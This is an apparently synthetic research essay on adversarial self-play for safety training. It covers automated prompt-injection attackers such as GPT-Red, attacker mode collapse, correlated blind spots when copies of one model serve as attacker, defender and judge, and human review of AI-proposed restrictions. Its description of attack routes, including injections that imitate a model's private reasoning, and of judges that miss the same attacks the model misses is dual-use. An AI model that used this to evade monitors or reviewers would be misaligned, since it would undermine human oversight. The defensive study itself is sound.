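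The defender gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for safe, helpful guidance. These rewards fit the theorem's assumption about refusals and encourage the defender to help where it safely can. Self-RedTeam, by contrast, rewards a harmless answer to a harmful request less than a refusal.

The 14-billion-parameter evaluator improved from 97.0% to 98.2% accuracy, but the 4-billion-parameter version reached only 56.2%. The test contained only examples on which two automatic labelling methods agreed, so it probably had few difficult cases. The defenders improved at all three sizes. For the largest, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 13.9% to 4.4%, with no clear loss of reasoning ability.

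A judge that keeps learning can also learn the wrong standard. Tan and colleagues caution that errors may grow as the three roles learn from one another. In the two-copy method, someone would need to check the judge's decisions against human decisions kept out of training.

### GPT-Red's loop

OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, the automated attacker for prompt injection, comes from a much larger version of self-play. Both sides start as models that can already reason well, and each iteration has seven steps:

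1. The training program picks a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as one tool response, and gives the attacker a goal.
3. The attacker refines its drafts and submits a final version.
4. Checks reject any attack that breaks the rules.
5. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished its original task.
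7. Both models learn from their rewards.

The game is usually not zero-sum. If an injected email makes the defender abandon its task without doing what the attacker wanted, neither side has succeeded. Liu and colleagues' theorem does not cover games like this. Requiring the defender to finish its task still discourages excessive caution, as harmless requests do in Self-RedTeam.

*GPT-Red* trained against a range of defenders, including OpenAI's most robust models up to GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI describes it as the largest documented safety training run.

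In smaller experiments, OpenAI found that defenders trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Defenders trained against frozen attackers were weaker, even when those attackers could test and refine their drafts. This seems to conflict with MAGIC, where the defender that faced a frozen attacker blocked more attacks. But the tasks were different, and MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned many rewriting strategies.

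OpenAI also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker had kept its older skills while learning to beat newer defences. Keeping older skills matters for a misusing copy because an update to the knowledge base could reopen a route that an earlier restriction had closed.

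### GPT-5.6 on attacks it had not seen

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that *GPT-Red* had produced, alongside the model's ordinary tasks. The results therefore show what a model can learn from a strong attacker's attacks, but they do not separate the effect of self-play from the effect of better attacks.

OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each broad type of task and the whole field of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. GPT-Red's success rate was below 4% in a separate exercise where it could try out its attacks on GPT-5.6. After correcting one grading error, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a 2025 competition.

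The largest improvement was against text that imitates the model's own private reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in other ways besides their exposure to GPT-Red, so the new training may not explain the whole gain. An attack success rate of nearly half on the hardest held-out test would be far too high for an assistant that guards something valuable.

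### Attackers that keep using the same trick

An attacker that is rewarded only for success can settle on one method and repeat it, a problem called mode collapse. The defender then learns to stop that method and little else. In the museum, the misusing copy might find many ways to exploit the alarm calendar and never look at the loan records.

An attacker trained alone is likely to rely on one tactic. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker facing a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and a measure of semantic variety was 17.8% higher. The attacker trained alone also often changed the meaning of the request it was meant to rewrite.

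Tan and colleagues separated the effect of joint training from that of a penalty for repetition. A higher diversity score means that the attacks resemble one another less:

| Attacker's training | Diversity score | Success against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training and repetition penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% |
| Joint training only | 0.514 | 90.9% |
| Repetition penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% |
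| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% |

Joint training preserved much more variety than the penalty did. The attacker trained with neither succeeded most often against the weak defender, but in fewer than 3% of cases against a stronger one. A high success rate against one target can therefore be a warning sign, because it would make a misusing copy look better than it is.

However, joint training does not always prevent collapse. In OpenAI's early experiments, self-play against a single defender often produced an attacker with a narrow set of tricks. Using several defenders with different weaknesses created an incentive to probe each one. When OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen models, attacks that beat one often failed against the others. Tan and colleagues also got better results with several defenders, for example raising the attack success rate against one test model from 22.8% to 29.1%.

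Tava (2026) followed the problem over a longer period of joint training in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In each of three runs, a Qwen model attacked a smaller Phi model for 12 rounds, with two updates to the attacker and one to the defender per round. By the end, the attacks on the same goal were 61% to 63% as varied as the untrained attacker's, and the success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

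Variety first rose in two of the runs, to as much as 166% of its starting level, and fell below 75% only after 10 to 12 attacker updates. A shorter experiment could have made joint training appear to increase variety. Tava had no comparison with a fixed defender, so the attackers' variety might have fallen even more without joint training. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) shows how such narrowing can carry over into the defender's training data, where the share of attacks that used a hypothetical scenario rose from 16% to 56% in six rounds.

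These results suggest that joint training slows mode collapse but does not reliably stop it. A misusing copy should probably train on several versions of the knowledge base with different restrictions, and the people running the training should track how many distinct routes it finds as well as how often it succeeds.

### When the defender's move is a restriction

Nobody appears to have trained two copies in a game where the defender restricts knowledge, so any account of how the training would have to change rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

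The order of play would be different. In Self-RedTeam, the defender sees a prompt before it replies. A restriction has to be in place before the attacker arrives, so the defending copy commits to a restriction R and the misusing copy then looks for its best strategy M. With the shop's score from earlier, the defending copy's problem becomes

max_R { A₀ − max_M A(M, R) − λ[L₀ − L(R)] }.

Under the restriction, A(M, R) is the share of attacks that succeed and L(R) is the share of answers that are correct. The other symbols mean the same as before.

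The safety theorem no longer holds for this game. Its proof requires a safe fallback that scores at least 0. The equivalent of refusing everything here is closing the whole store, which would score 29 − 0.5 × 94 = −18 points with the shop's starting rates and λ = 0.5, worse than doing nothing. The defending copy could also get its highest score by leaving a route open. If a restriction prevented the last 3 points of attack success but reduced staff answers by 10 points, it would score −2. Serious harms would still need a firm limit on successful attacks, because even a perfectly trained defending copy would leave a route open if that scored higher.

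Feedback would also be slower. A judge can score a reply straight away, but the shop tested each restriction with 200 attacks and 200 staff questions. If the defending copy had to learn from 26,000 restrictions, as many as the requests in Self-RedTeam, testing them all would take 10.4 million conversations. Smaller tests would be faster but much less reliable, so training could use them to discard obviously bad proposals and save the full test for the rest.

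Restrictions would also affect later rounds, because a hidden document stays hidden. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, a reply to one prompt does not change what the next attacker can ask. Suppose the shop has ten misuse routes, and the misusing copy finds one per round. Closing a route prevents 2 points of attack success once the copy has found it. A narrow restriction closes one route and lowers the score for staff answers by 1 point, while a broad one closes all ten and lowers it by 3. If lost staff answers count at half weight, the narrow restriction scores 1.5 points in the first round and the broad one only 0.5, because nobody has found the other routes yet. After ten rounds, ten narrow restrictions would have scored 15 points in total, and the broad one 18.5. The defending copy can learn to prefer the broad restriction only if its reward covers several rounds. The training program could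 let the copies play ten rounds on a practice store, score the whole sequence, and then restore the original store.

Mistakes would also affect more people, because a needless restriction affects everyone who needs the document until somebody reverses it, while a wrongful refusal in Self-RedTeam spoils one reply. The shop's staff ask 1,000 questions a week, so a drop of one percentage point in the share answered successfully means 10 more failed answers a week. The practice stores should therefore include harmless new items that look dangerous, and the defending copy should be rewarded for leaving them alone. The misusing copy could write some of these, much as Self-RedTeam's attacker makes harmless requests look suspicious.

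## What two copies of the same model both miss

Two copies of the same model can fail together in three ways. If both roles share one set of weights during training, an update that helps the defender can weaken the attacker. Copies with separate weights can still overlook the same ways to misuse the knowledge, because they began as the same model. A judge that is also a copy of the model may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the other two.

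### A defender that refuses everything

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) first argues that the safety theorem behind Self-RedTeam cannot distinguish a useless defender from an ideal one, then turns to shared weights.

Suppose the attacker only asks for the museum's alarm dates, and the best possible score for a reply is 0. A defender that refuses everything scores 0, and the two sides are at equilibrium because neither could do better by changing. An ideal defender, which protects the alarm dates and answers every harmless question well, also scores 0 against this attacker and is also at equilibrium. The two defenders get the same score because they differ only on questions the attacker never asks.

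This objection to the theorem is sound, but it is weaker against Self-RedTeam, which also rewards the defender for answering harmless requests. Under those rewards, if the defender refused everything, the attacker would do best to send harmless requests, and the defender would then gain by answering them.

### Opposing updates to one set of weights

In Self-RedTeam, one model writes both the attack and the reply, so an update for either role changes both. La Malfa and colleagues write the combined update as

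∇J_D + ∇J_A = E[ r(a, d) × (∇ log π(d | a) − ∇ log π(a)) ].

J_D and J_A are the average rewards of the defender and the attacker, and r(a, d) is the judge's score for prompt a and reply d. The model writes the prompt with probability π(a) and the reply with probability π(d | a). The gradient, ∇, is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest.

If the defender gives a safe and helpful reply, r is positive, and the update makes that reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, r is −1, and the update makes the attack more likely and the unsafe reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict because they act on the same weights at the same time, so the model settles into a compromise and is neither a strong attacker nor a strong defender.

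The expression holds only if training adjusts each role through the text that role wrote, as in Self-RedTeam. Otherwise, because the two rewards are exact opposites, their full gradients would cancel to zero.

Suppose the two roles' updates collide in a model with just two weights. The defender's update would change the weights by +2 and −1, and the attacker's by −1 and +2. Together they change each weight by +1, and each role makes only a fifth of the progress it would have made alone. If the defender needed to change only one weight and the attacker only the other, both could learn at full speed.

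La Malfa and colleagues derive that this interference can happen, but they do not measure how strong it is. *Reflections and Fragments* found only a slight conflict, which suggests that the interference may be weak. The model also gets different instructions for attack and defence, and a large model may be able to learn a separate behaviour for each.

### What separate adapters change

The proposed remedy freezes the original model and gives the attacker and defender separate adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Training one role then changes only that role's adapter. The roles still influence each other through the prompts and replies they exchange. In the largest version, the adapters added about 250 million weights to a model with 14 billion, and training took five hours on three graphics processors.

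La Malfa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes this way, using Self-RedTeam's code, judge and source of training prompts. They tested the attackers from the two smaller sizes against the original Qwen models and in cross-play, where each method's attacker faces the other method's defender. The figures below are the share of 100 harmful requests on which GPT-5.4 judged that the target gave substantial harmful help.

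| Attacker | Against original Qwen, 3B | Against original Qwen, 7B | Cross-play, 3B | Cross-play, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 18% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | 35% | 24% | 17% | 18% |

All four gaps are slightly larger than their margins of error. The tests against the original models are the better evidence because both attackers faced the same target. In cross-play, a gap could come from a stronger attacker or a weaker opposing defender.

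Even so, separating the roles may not explain the whole gain. Self-RedTeam changes all of a model's weights, and its 3-billion-parameter version lost some general ability. That version's average on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the version with adapters scored 73.8%. The smaller Self-RedTeam attacker also often failed to write an attack and instead gave advice on improving the prompt. Damage from training could therefore partly explain why it was weak. A single adapter trained in both roles would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, but La Malfa and colleagues report no such run.

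The results for defence are mixed across seven measures of resistance to harmful prompts. For the smallest model, the adapters did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven. For the middle-sized model, each method did better on three and they tied on one. For the largest, Self-RedTeam did better on five. Adapter training was also less stable. One run on the middle-sized model collapsed between steps 50 and 100, after which every disguised attack in the WildJailbreak test succeeded.

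Self-RedTeam's developers, Liu and colleagues, reported that disguised WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 48.9% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version. La Malfa and colleagues measured 72.6%. The original Qwen model also resisted 92% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT set in one study and 47% in the other. The two groups must have tested differently, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

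Liu and colleagues' results show that a defender can improve a good deal while sharing weights with its attacker, but La Malfa and colleagues' results suggest that this attacker may be weak. A developer who only wants a safer chatbot might accept that. In the two-copy method, however, the misusing copy's success rate helps decide whether anyone restricts a new item, so a weak attacker makes dangerous knowledge look safe. Since adapters need few resources, there is little reason to train both copies on one set of weights.

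Adapters did not clearly broaden the search. The 7-billion-parameter attacker wrote attacks averaging about 251 tokens, compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam, and often placed the request inside an elaborate scenario. But the two methods' attacks were about equally varied when measured by similarity in meaning.

### Routes that both copies overlook

Suppose a knowledge base contains 1,000 routes to misuse. The misusing copy fails to find 100 of them, and the defending copy's restrictions would leave 100 open. If the copies' errors are independent, both will miss about 10 routes. If they miss the same routes, both will miss all 100, and the second copy adds nothing as a check on the first.

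Real copies probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a model from software engineering to explain why. The same equation fits the two copies. Let m(x) be the chance that the misusing copy misses route x, and n(x) the chance that the defending copy does. Then

P(both miss) = E[m] × E[n] + Cov(m, n).

The product is what independence would give. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the routes that are hard for one copy are also hard for the other. Suppose each copy misses 2% of the easy routes, which make up 90% of the total, and 82% of the hard ones. Each still misses 10% overall, but both miss

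0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%.

This happens even if the copies work in separate sessions and never see each other's notes, because they find the same things difficult.

People who work independently also make some of the same mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written independently from one specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. According to Ghanem, their 48 programs, from five coding agents running 23 models, also shared many failures, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so variety helped a lot without making the failures independent.

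Ghanem hypothesizes that errors are more closely linked when the same model builds, defends and attacks a system, because its training also shapes what it flags as suspicious. This is plausible, but Ghanem ran no experiment.

### Measuring how alike the errors are

Ghanem would measure independence instead of assuming it from the name of the developer. The proposed measure is a coincident-failure ratio, ρ (rho), which compares how often two systems fail together with how often they would if their errors were independent. For the two copies, this becomes

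ρ = P(both miss) / (P(misusing copy misses) × P(defending copy misses)).

A ratio of 1 means that the copies fail independently, and a higher one means that they tend to fail together. The museum could estimate the ratio with planted routes, such as the invented treasure clues described earlier. People outside the team would write 200 of them. The misusing copy would search for them, and the defending copy would propose restrictions without seeing the misusing copy's results. If each copy missed 20 routes and both missed 14 of the same ones, ρ would be 0.07 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 7. If the copies failed independently, they would both miss only about two of the same routes. A test of this size can distinguish 14 joint misses from the expected two, but it can't distinguish four from two.

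The museum should report the miss rates along with the ratio, because the highest possible ρ is 10 when each copy misses 10% of routes but only 2 when each misses half. Ghanem also recommends measuring each type of fault separately, repeating the test whenever a model changes, and keeping the test cases secret so that nobody can prepare for them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a different scale. In its simplest form, it is

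κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two copies that each find 90% of routes would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Any two accurate models agree most of the time, so their agreement has to be corrected for chance. The full version of this correction, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

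| How the copies' errors are related | Both miss, per 1,000 routes | ρ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Both find the same routes hard | 68 | 6.8 | 0.64 |
| Identical | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. It also reports that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although nobody had publicly described a connection between them. The fact that two models come from different developers is therefore weak evidence that they make different mistakes. All these models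 are old by now, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from searching a store for misuse routes.

Yang and colleagues' software contest is a more recent and relevant comparison. GPT-6-Sol missed about 9% of attacks overall but 31% of those that Claude Sonnet 5 had missed. This gives a ρ of about 3.4, so the two reviewers' errors were clearly related. But using both would have left only about 5% of attacks undetected, compared with 15% for Sonnet 5 alone. Another developer's model can therefore be well worth adding even if its errors are far from independent.

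### A judge with the same mistaken beliefs

A judge from the same model creates a separate problem because it affects what counts as a success. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark, without an answer key, other models' written answers to exam-style questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

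In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, against 41% for the small Qwen model). The bias also appeared between models from different families, so choosing a judge from another family may not remove it. The study found a correlation but did not establish its cause.

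In the two-copy method, a shared mistake could lead to an unnecessary restriction, for example if the misusing copy bases a plan on a false belief about alarms and the judge accepts it. It would be worse if the judge missed a real attack route. Suppose the judge overlooks 12 of the 58 successful account takeovers in the shop's test. A restriction that stops the other 46 would appear to stop every attack, although 6% of attempts would still succeed. During training, the misusing copy would get no reward for those 12, so it would learn to stop trying the routes the judge misses.

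The shop can avoid most of this by having a program check whether the attacker got into the practice account. Ghanem favours such checks because a program with fixed rules does not share a language model's beliefs. But the program covers only what somebody thought to specify, so a check for account takeovers will not detect that the assistant has revealed a customer's address.

### Which remedy helps with which problem

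| Remedy | Opposing updates to shared weights | Routes both copies miss | Judge's shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | Removes them | No direct help | No help |
| More attackers from the same model | Helps only if each has its own weights | Finds more of the rare routes | No help |
| Another developer's model as an attacker | Helps only if it replaces the shared attacker in training | Often helps, but needs measuring | No help |
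| Attacks written by people | No help | Covers routes those people think of | Helps if people also mark the results |
| Judge from another developer | No help | No direct help | Helps if its mistakes differ |
| Program that checks a fixed fact | No help | No direct help | Removes them for that fact |

Adding attackers from the same model helps with routes that the model finds occasionally. If one copy misses a hard route 82% of the time, ten independent attempts all miss it only about 14% of the time. But if the model never comes up with a particular route, a thousand copies will miss it too. The museum would learn more from one attacker that misses different routes than from more copies of the same model.

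People can think of attack routes that no model suggests, but testers have to report the results for human-written attacks separately. Liu and colleagues included 100 human-written jailbreaks among the 1,500 attacks in one benchmark and gave a single score for the whole set. The largest Self-RedTeam model lowered the overall success rate from 13.1% to 6.4%, which does not show how well it resisted the human-written attacks. People should also write their attacks before seeing the misusing copy's results, which could easily narrow their ideas.

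### Why use the same model at all

The best reason to use a copy is that it has the same knowledge as the system. If the museum's assistant learned about a famous theft in pre-training, its copy probably did too and can combine that knowledge with the alarm calendar. Another developer's model might have less information about the theft and miss the connection. The advantage is greatest for private knowledge the assistant gained in a training update, because no outside model has it.

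A copy has a much smaller advantage over an outside model when the new knowledge is stored in documents. The museum can let the outside model search the same store and question the same assistant, so it lacks only what is in the assistant's weights. The museum may still prefer a copy if it doesn't want to send its alarm calendar to another company. A copy also needs little extra memory, because two adapters can share one base model.

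Similar models may have less to teach each other. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers across 15 language tasks, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The study did not test an attacker against a defender, but two copies that already know the same things could also learn less from each other in that setting.

A thief also has no reason to use the same model as the museum. Someone who questions the assistant with another developer's model may find the routes that both copies overlooked. For documents, the museum should therefore use at least one attacker from another developer as well as the copy, and run that model itself if the documents are confidential.

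For a training update, the museum can ask an updated copy which questions are worth trying, since that copy has the new knowledge. The frozen misusing copy can then use those questions in both arms of the uplift test, as long as the questions do not contain the new knowledge.

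## Human review of the proposed restrictions

Tests can show how many attacks a restriction stops and how many ordinary questions it leaves unanswered. But in the two-copy method, a person decides whether the protection is worth the loss.

In an invented example, a university runs an assistant for students and staff. Somebody adds the schedule for moving exam papers from the print room to the exam halls to the assistant's knowledge base. The misusing copy combines the schedule with the room bookings and finds an hour when the papers are in an otherwise empty room. The defending copy proposes letting only the exams office retrieve the schedule.

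### What the reviewer decides

The reviewer decides how much legitimate use to give up. Every failed answer lowers the defending copy's score by the same amount. Suppose one of the 200 test questions comes from the disability team, which uses the schedule to prepare large-print papers. Losing that answer lowers the score by only half a percentage point, but a student could arrive at an exam and find no paper she can read.

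Deciding who should have access also takes knowledge that may not be in the store. For example, the university might have promised the schedule to an outside company that supplies invigilators, who don't have staff accounts.

The claimed harm may not be real either. A judge can check that the plan's room and hour match the documents, but the plan would still fail if a porter has sat in that room since a theft last year. The reviewer can find out about the porter with a phone call. She is much less likely to notice a second route to the papers, so her approval should not replace further attacks.

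*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends against giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. A security manager who is blamed for stolen papers but not for unanswered questions has a reason to approve every proposed restriction. The author of the schedule has a reason to reject them all.

### The review file

The reviewer needs a short file that starts with the new item and a summary of the attack, without details that only an attacker would need. The test results come next, followed by a list of the questions that the model can no longer answer properly under the restriction, grouped by the team that asked them. The file should also name the item's owner and include any objection she has. The defending copy's proposal and its reasons come last.

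The proposal comes last because the reviewer should write down her own view before she reads it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it.

The file should describe effects instead of commands. "Porters will no longer get delivery times" is easier to judge than the name of a permission group. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, people approved an action after seeing a prompt that did not make the action's effect clear. In 80, actions went ahead without a prompt, in some cases because users had switched off prompts that appeared hundreds of times per session. Some reports involved both.

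A clear layout may save reviewers time without preventing their mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for errors in the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

The reviewer can then make one of five decisions:

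| Decision | When it fits | Exam schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The harm is real and the losses are acceptable | Only the exams office keeps access |
| Narrow | The restriction blocks people who need the item | Porters and the disability team keep access too |
| Reject | The harm is not real, or the losses are too great | The papers are never unguarded |
| Approve for a trial period | The side effects are uncertain | Restrict access for one exam season and count the complaints |
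| Send to a domain expert | The decision depends on knowledge the reviewer lacks | Ask the head of exams how the papers travel |

A narrowed restriction is a new restriction, so it has to go through the tests again. A trial needs an end date and a rule, written at the start, for deciding whether the restriction becomes permanent.

Rejecting or narrowing a proposal should take no more effort than approving it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures that they believed an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong missed more errors than the others, though they also rejected fewer correct figures. The university's reviewer should therefore be able to write "porters need this" and let the defending copy draft the narrower version. By contrast, Amazon's system for AI agents can hand control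 back to a person, who changes the details of an action before it goes ahead, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

### Restrictions that cannot wait

If the schedule arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and the reviewer starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday, the route stays open for 63 hours. The system could instead impose an emergency restriction and ask for approval afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested this for a knowledge base, so the design has to rely on reasoning.

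People should write the list of harms that justify an emergency restriction, because a defending copy that could declare emergencies freely could avoid review altogether. The restriction should change permissions without deleting anything, so that anyone on duty can undo it. Staff who lose access should see the reason and a number to call.

Every emergency restriction should expire. A limit of 72 hours would cover the weekend and leave the reviewer most of Monday to decide. If the system imposed two emergency restrictions a day and one in ten were a mistake, staff would lose access to an item by mistake about once every five days, but never for more than three days. The limit also helps if somebody adds alarming documents to make the assistant hide useful ones.

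The expiry date creates a risk, because the exam papers could be exposed if a restriction expires before a busy reviewer acts. But if restrictions renewed automatically, nobody would ever have to review them. A reasonable compromise is to alert a second person 12 hours before a restriction expires and allow one extension, which only a person can grant.

### A day's work

Suppose the university adds 500 items a day and 3% of them lead to a proposal. That makes 15 proposals, or five hours of work at 20 minutes each. Suppose also that 10% of proposals are unsound, because they block necessary work or leave the route open, and that the reviewer catches 70% of those. The number of unsound changes that pass each day is

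500 × 0.03 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.45.

That is nearly one every two days, or about 164 a year.

The reviewer will also reject some sound proposals. If she rejects 10% of the 13.5 sound ones, about 1.35 routes stay open each day, three times the number of unsound changes that pass. The university should therefore check a sample of her rejections as well as her approvals. It should also check a few of the 485 items that led to no proposal, because otherwise no person will look at them.

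These assumptions are invented, but research on AI-written software patches and on automation bias gives some idea of whether they are realistic.

### Evidence from AI-written patches

People who review AI-written security patches do a similar job, deciding whether a change that has passed automated tests should take effect.

CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, finds and repairs security flaws. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, report that it contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months. Automatic checks discarded weaker patches, and human researchers reviewed the rest before submitting them. In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its service for finding flaws in open-source software. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that Google's engineers still review the patches, but only as "a temporary measure during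 this beta phase". Kilian and Ingram also acknowledge that many projects have received AI patches that took more time than they saved. Neither post reports how often reviewers rejected patches, so the reviewers' contribution is hard to judge.

The AI Cyber Challenge provides better evidence on what automatic tests miss. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) describes a test of two AI repair tools, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on the 63 flaws from the final. Claude Code produced patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, and MultiRetrieval did so for 57. Experts found that 20 of Claude Code's patches and 26 of MultiRetrieval's were wrong, although all the wrong patches had stopped the known attack and passed the program's ordinary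 tests.

Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. Others repaired the fault in one location but not another, or changed the program's behaviour in ways the tests didn't cover. A restriction could fail similarly, for example by hiding the exam schedule but not an email that repeats it.

The leading competitors did better than the two basic tools, but 16% of the winning team's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong. The winners' own report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), gives a less favourable count. The team submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws, and the organisers credited 31 after inspecting them by hand. These systems date from 2025 and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but assuming that only 10% of tested proposals are unsound still looks optimistic.

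Twenty minutes may also be too short. Checking each basic tool's patches took one person-week, or 42 to 45 minutes per flaw in a 40-hour week. The comparison is rough because some flaws had several patches, and a permission change is probably easier to check than a program.

The experts in that study were checking patches for research, whereas *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers under ordinary commercial pressure. In June 2025, a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

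Over the same period, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. However, He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses many defects. They also studied only one company, where developers chose when to start using AI. Silent approval can be the right response to a simple change, so the results don't establish that review became worse as it became thinner.

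### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Its effect on reviewers depends on the kind of mistake. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors they had to apply the reporting rules to find, although the rules were on the screen. A restriction that blocks the disability team is probably closer to these rule-based errors, because nothing in the proposal looks wrong.

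The assumed catch rate of 70% is also a little higher than the rate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants in that study who had to approve an agent's actions as it worked stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond its task, allowing 96 of 238.

Professionals make these mistakes too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Their diagnostic scores were 14 points lower when the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed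 was an AI's rating. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the rating was correct, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the result. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, physicians who received a chatbot's assessments wrote notes that were indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot, but it does not show that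 they would have caught a serious error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

The university has good reason to send difficult exam proposals to the head of exams, then, but not to assume that she will always catch the mistake. With less optimistic assumptions, the daily load becomes:

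| Assumptions for 15 proposals a day | Review time | Unsound proposals | Unsound changes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes each, 10% unsound, 70% caught | 5 hours | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 20% unsound | 5 hours | 3 | 0.90 |
| 31% caught | 5 hours | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 45 minutes each, 20% unsound, 31% caught | 11.25 hours | 3 | 2.07 |

The last row would require two reviewers and still let through two unsound changes a day.

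### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

A high approval rate may only mean that most proposals are sound. If 10% are unsound and the reviewer catches 70% of those, she should reject or change about 7% of all proposals. Her chance of approving 60 in a row, or four days' worth, is then about 1.3% (0.93⁶⁰), so a run that long would justify a closer look.

Reviewers may also agree with a proposal because the AI has influenced them. In an experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people choosing between job candidates showed little bias without AI suggestions, but matched the AI's choices about 90% of the time when its suggestions were severely biased. Reviewers could judge some items without seeing a proposal, so that those decisions can be compared with the ones they make after seeing one. *AI Agents Push Humans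 Out of the Loop* suggests moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and tracking whether they disagree with the AI less over time.

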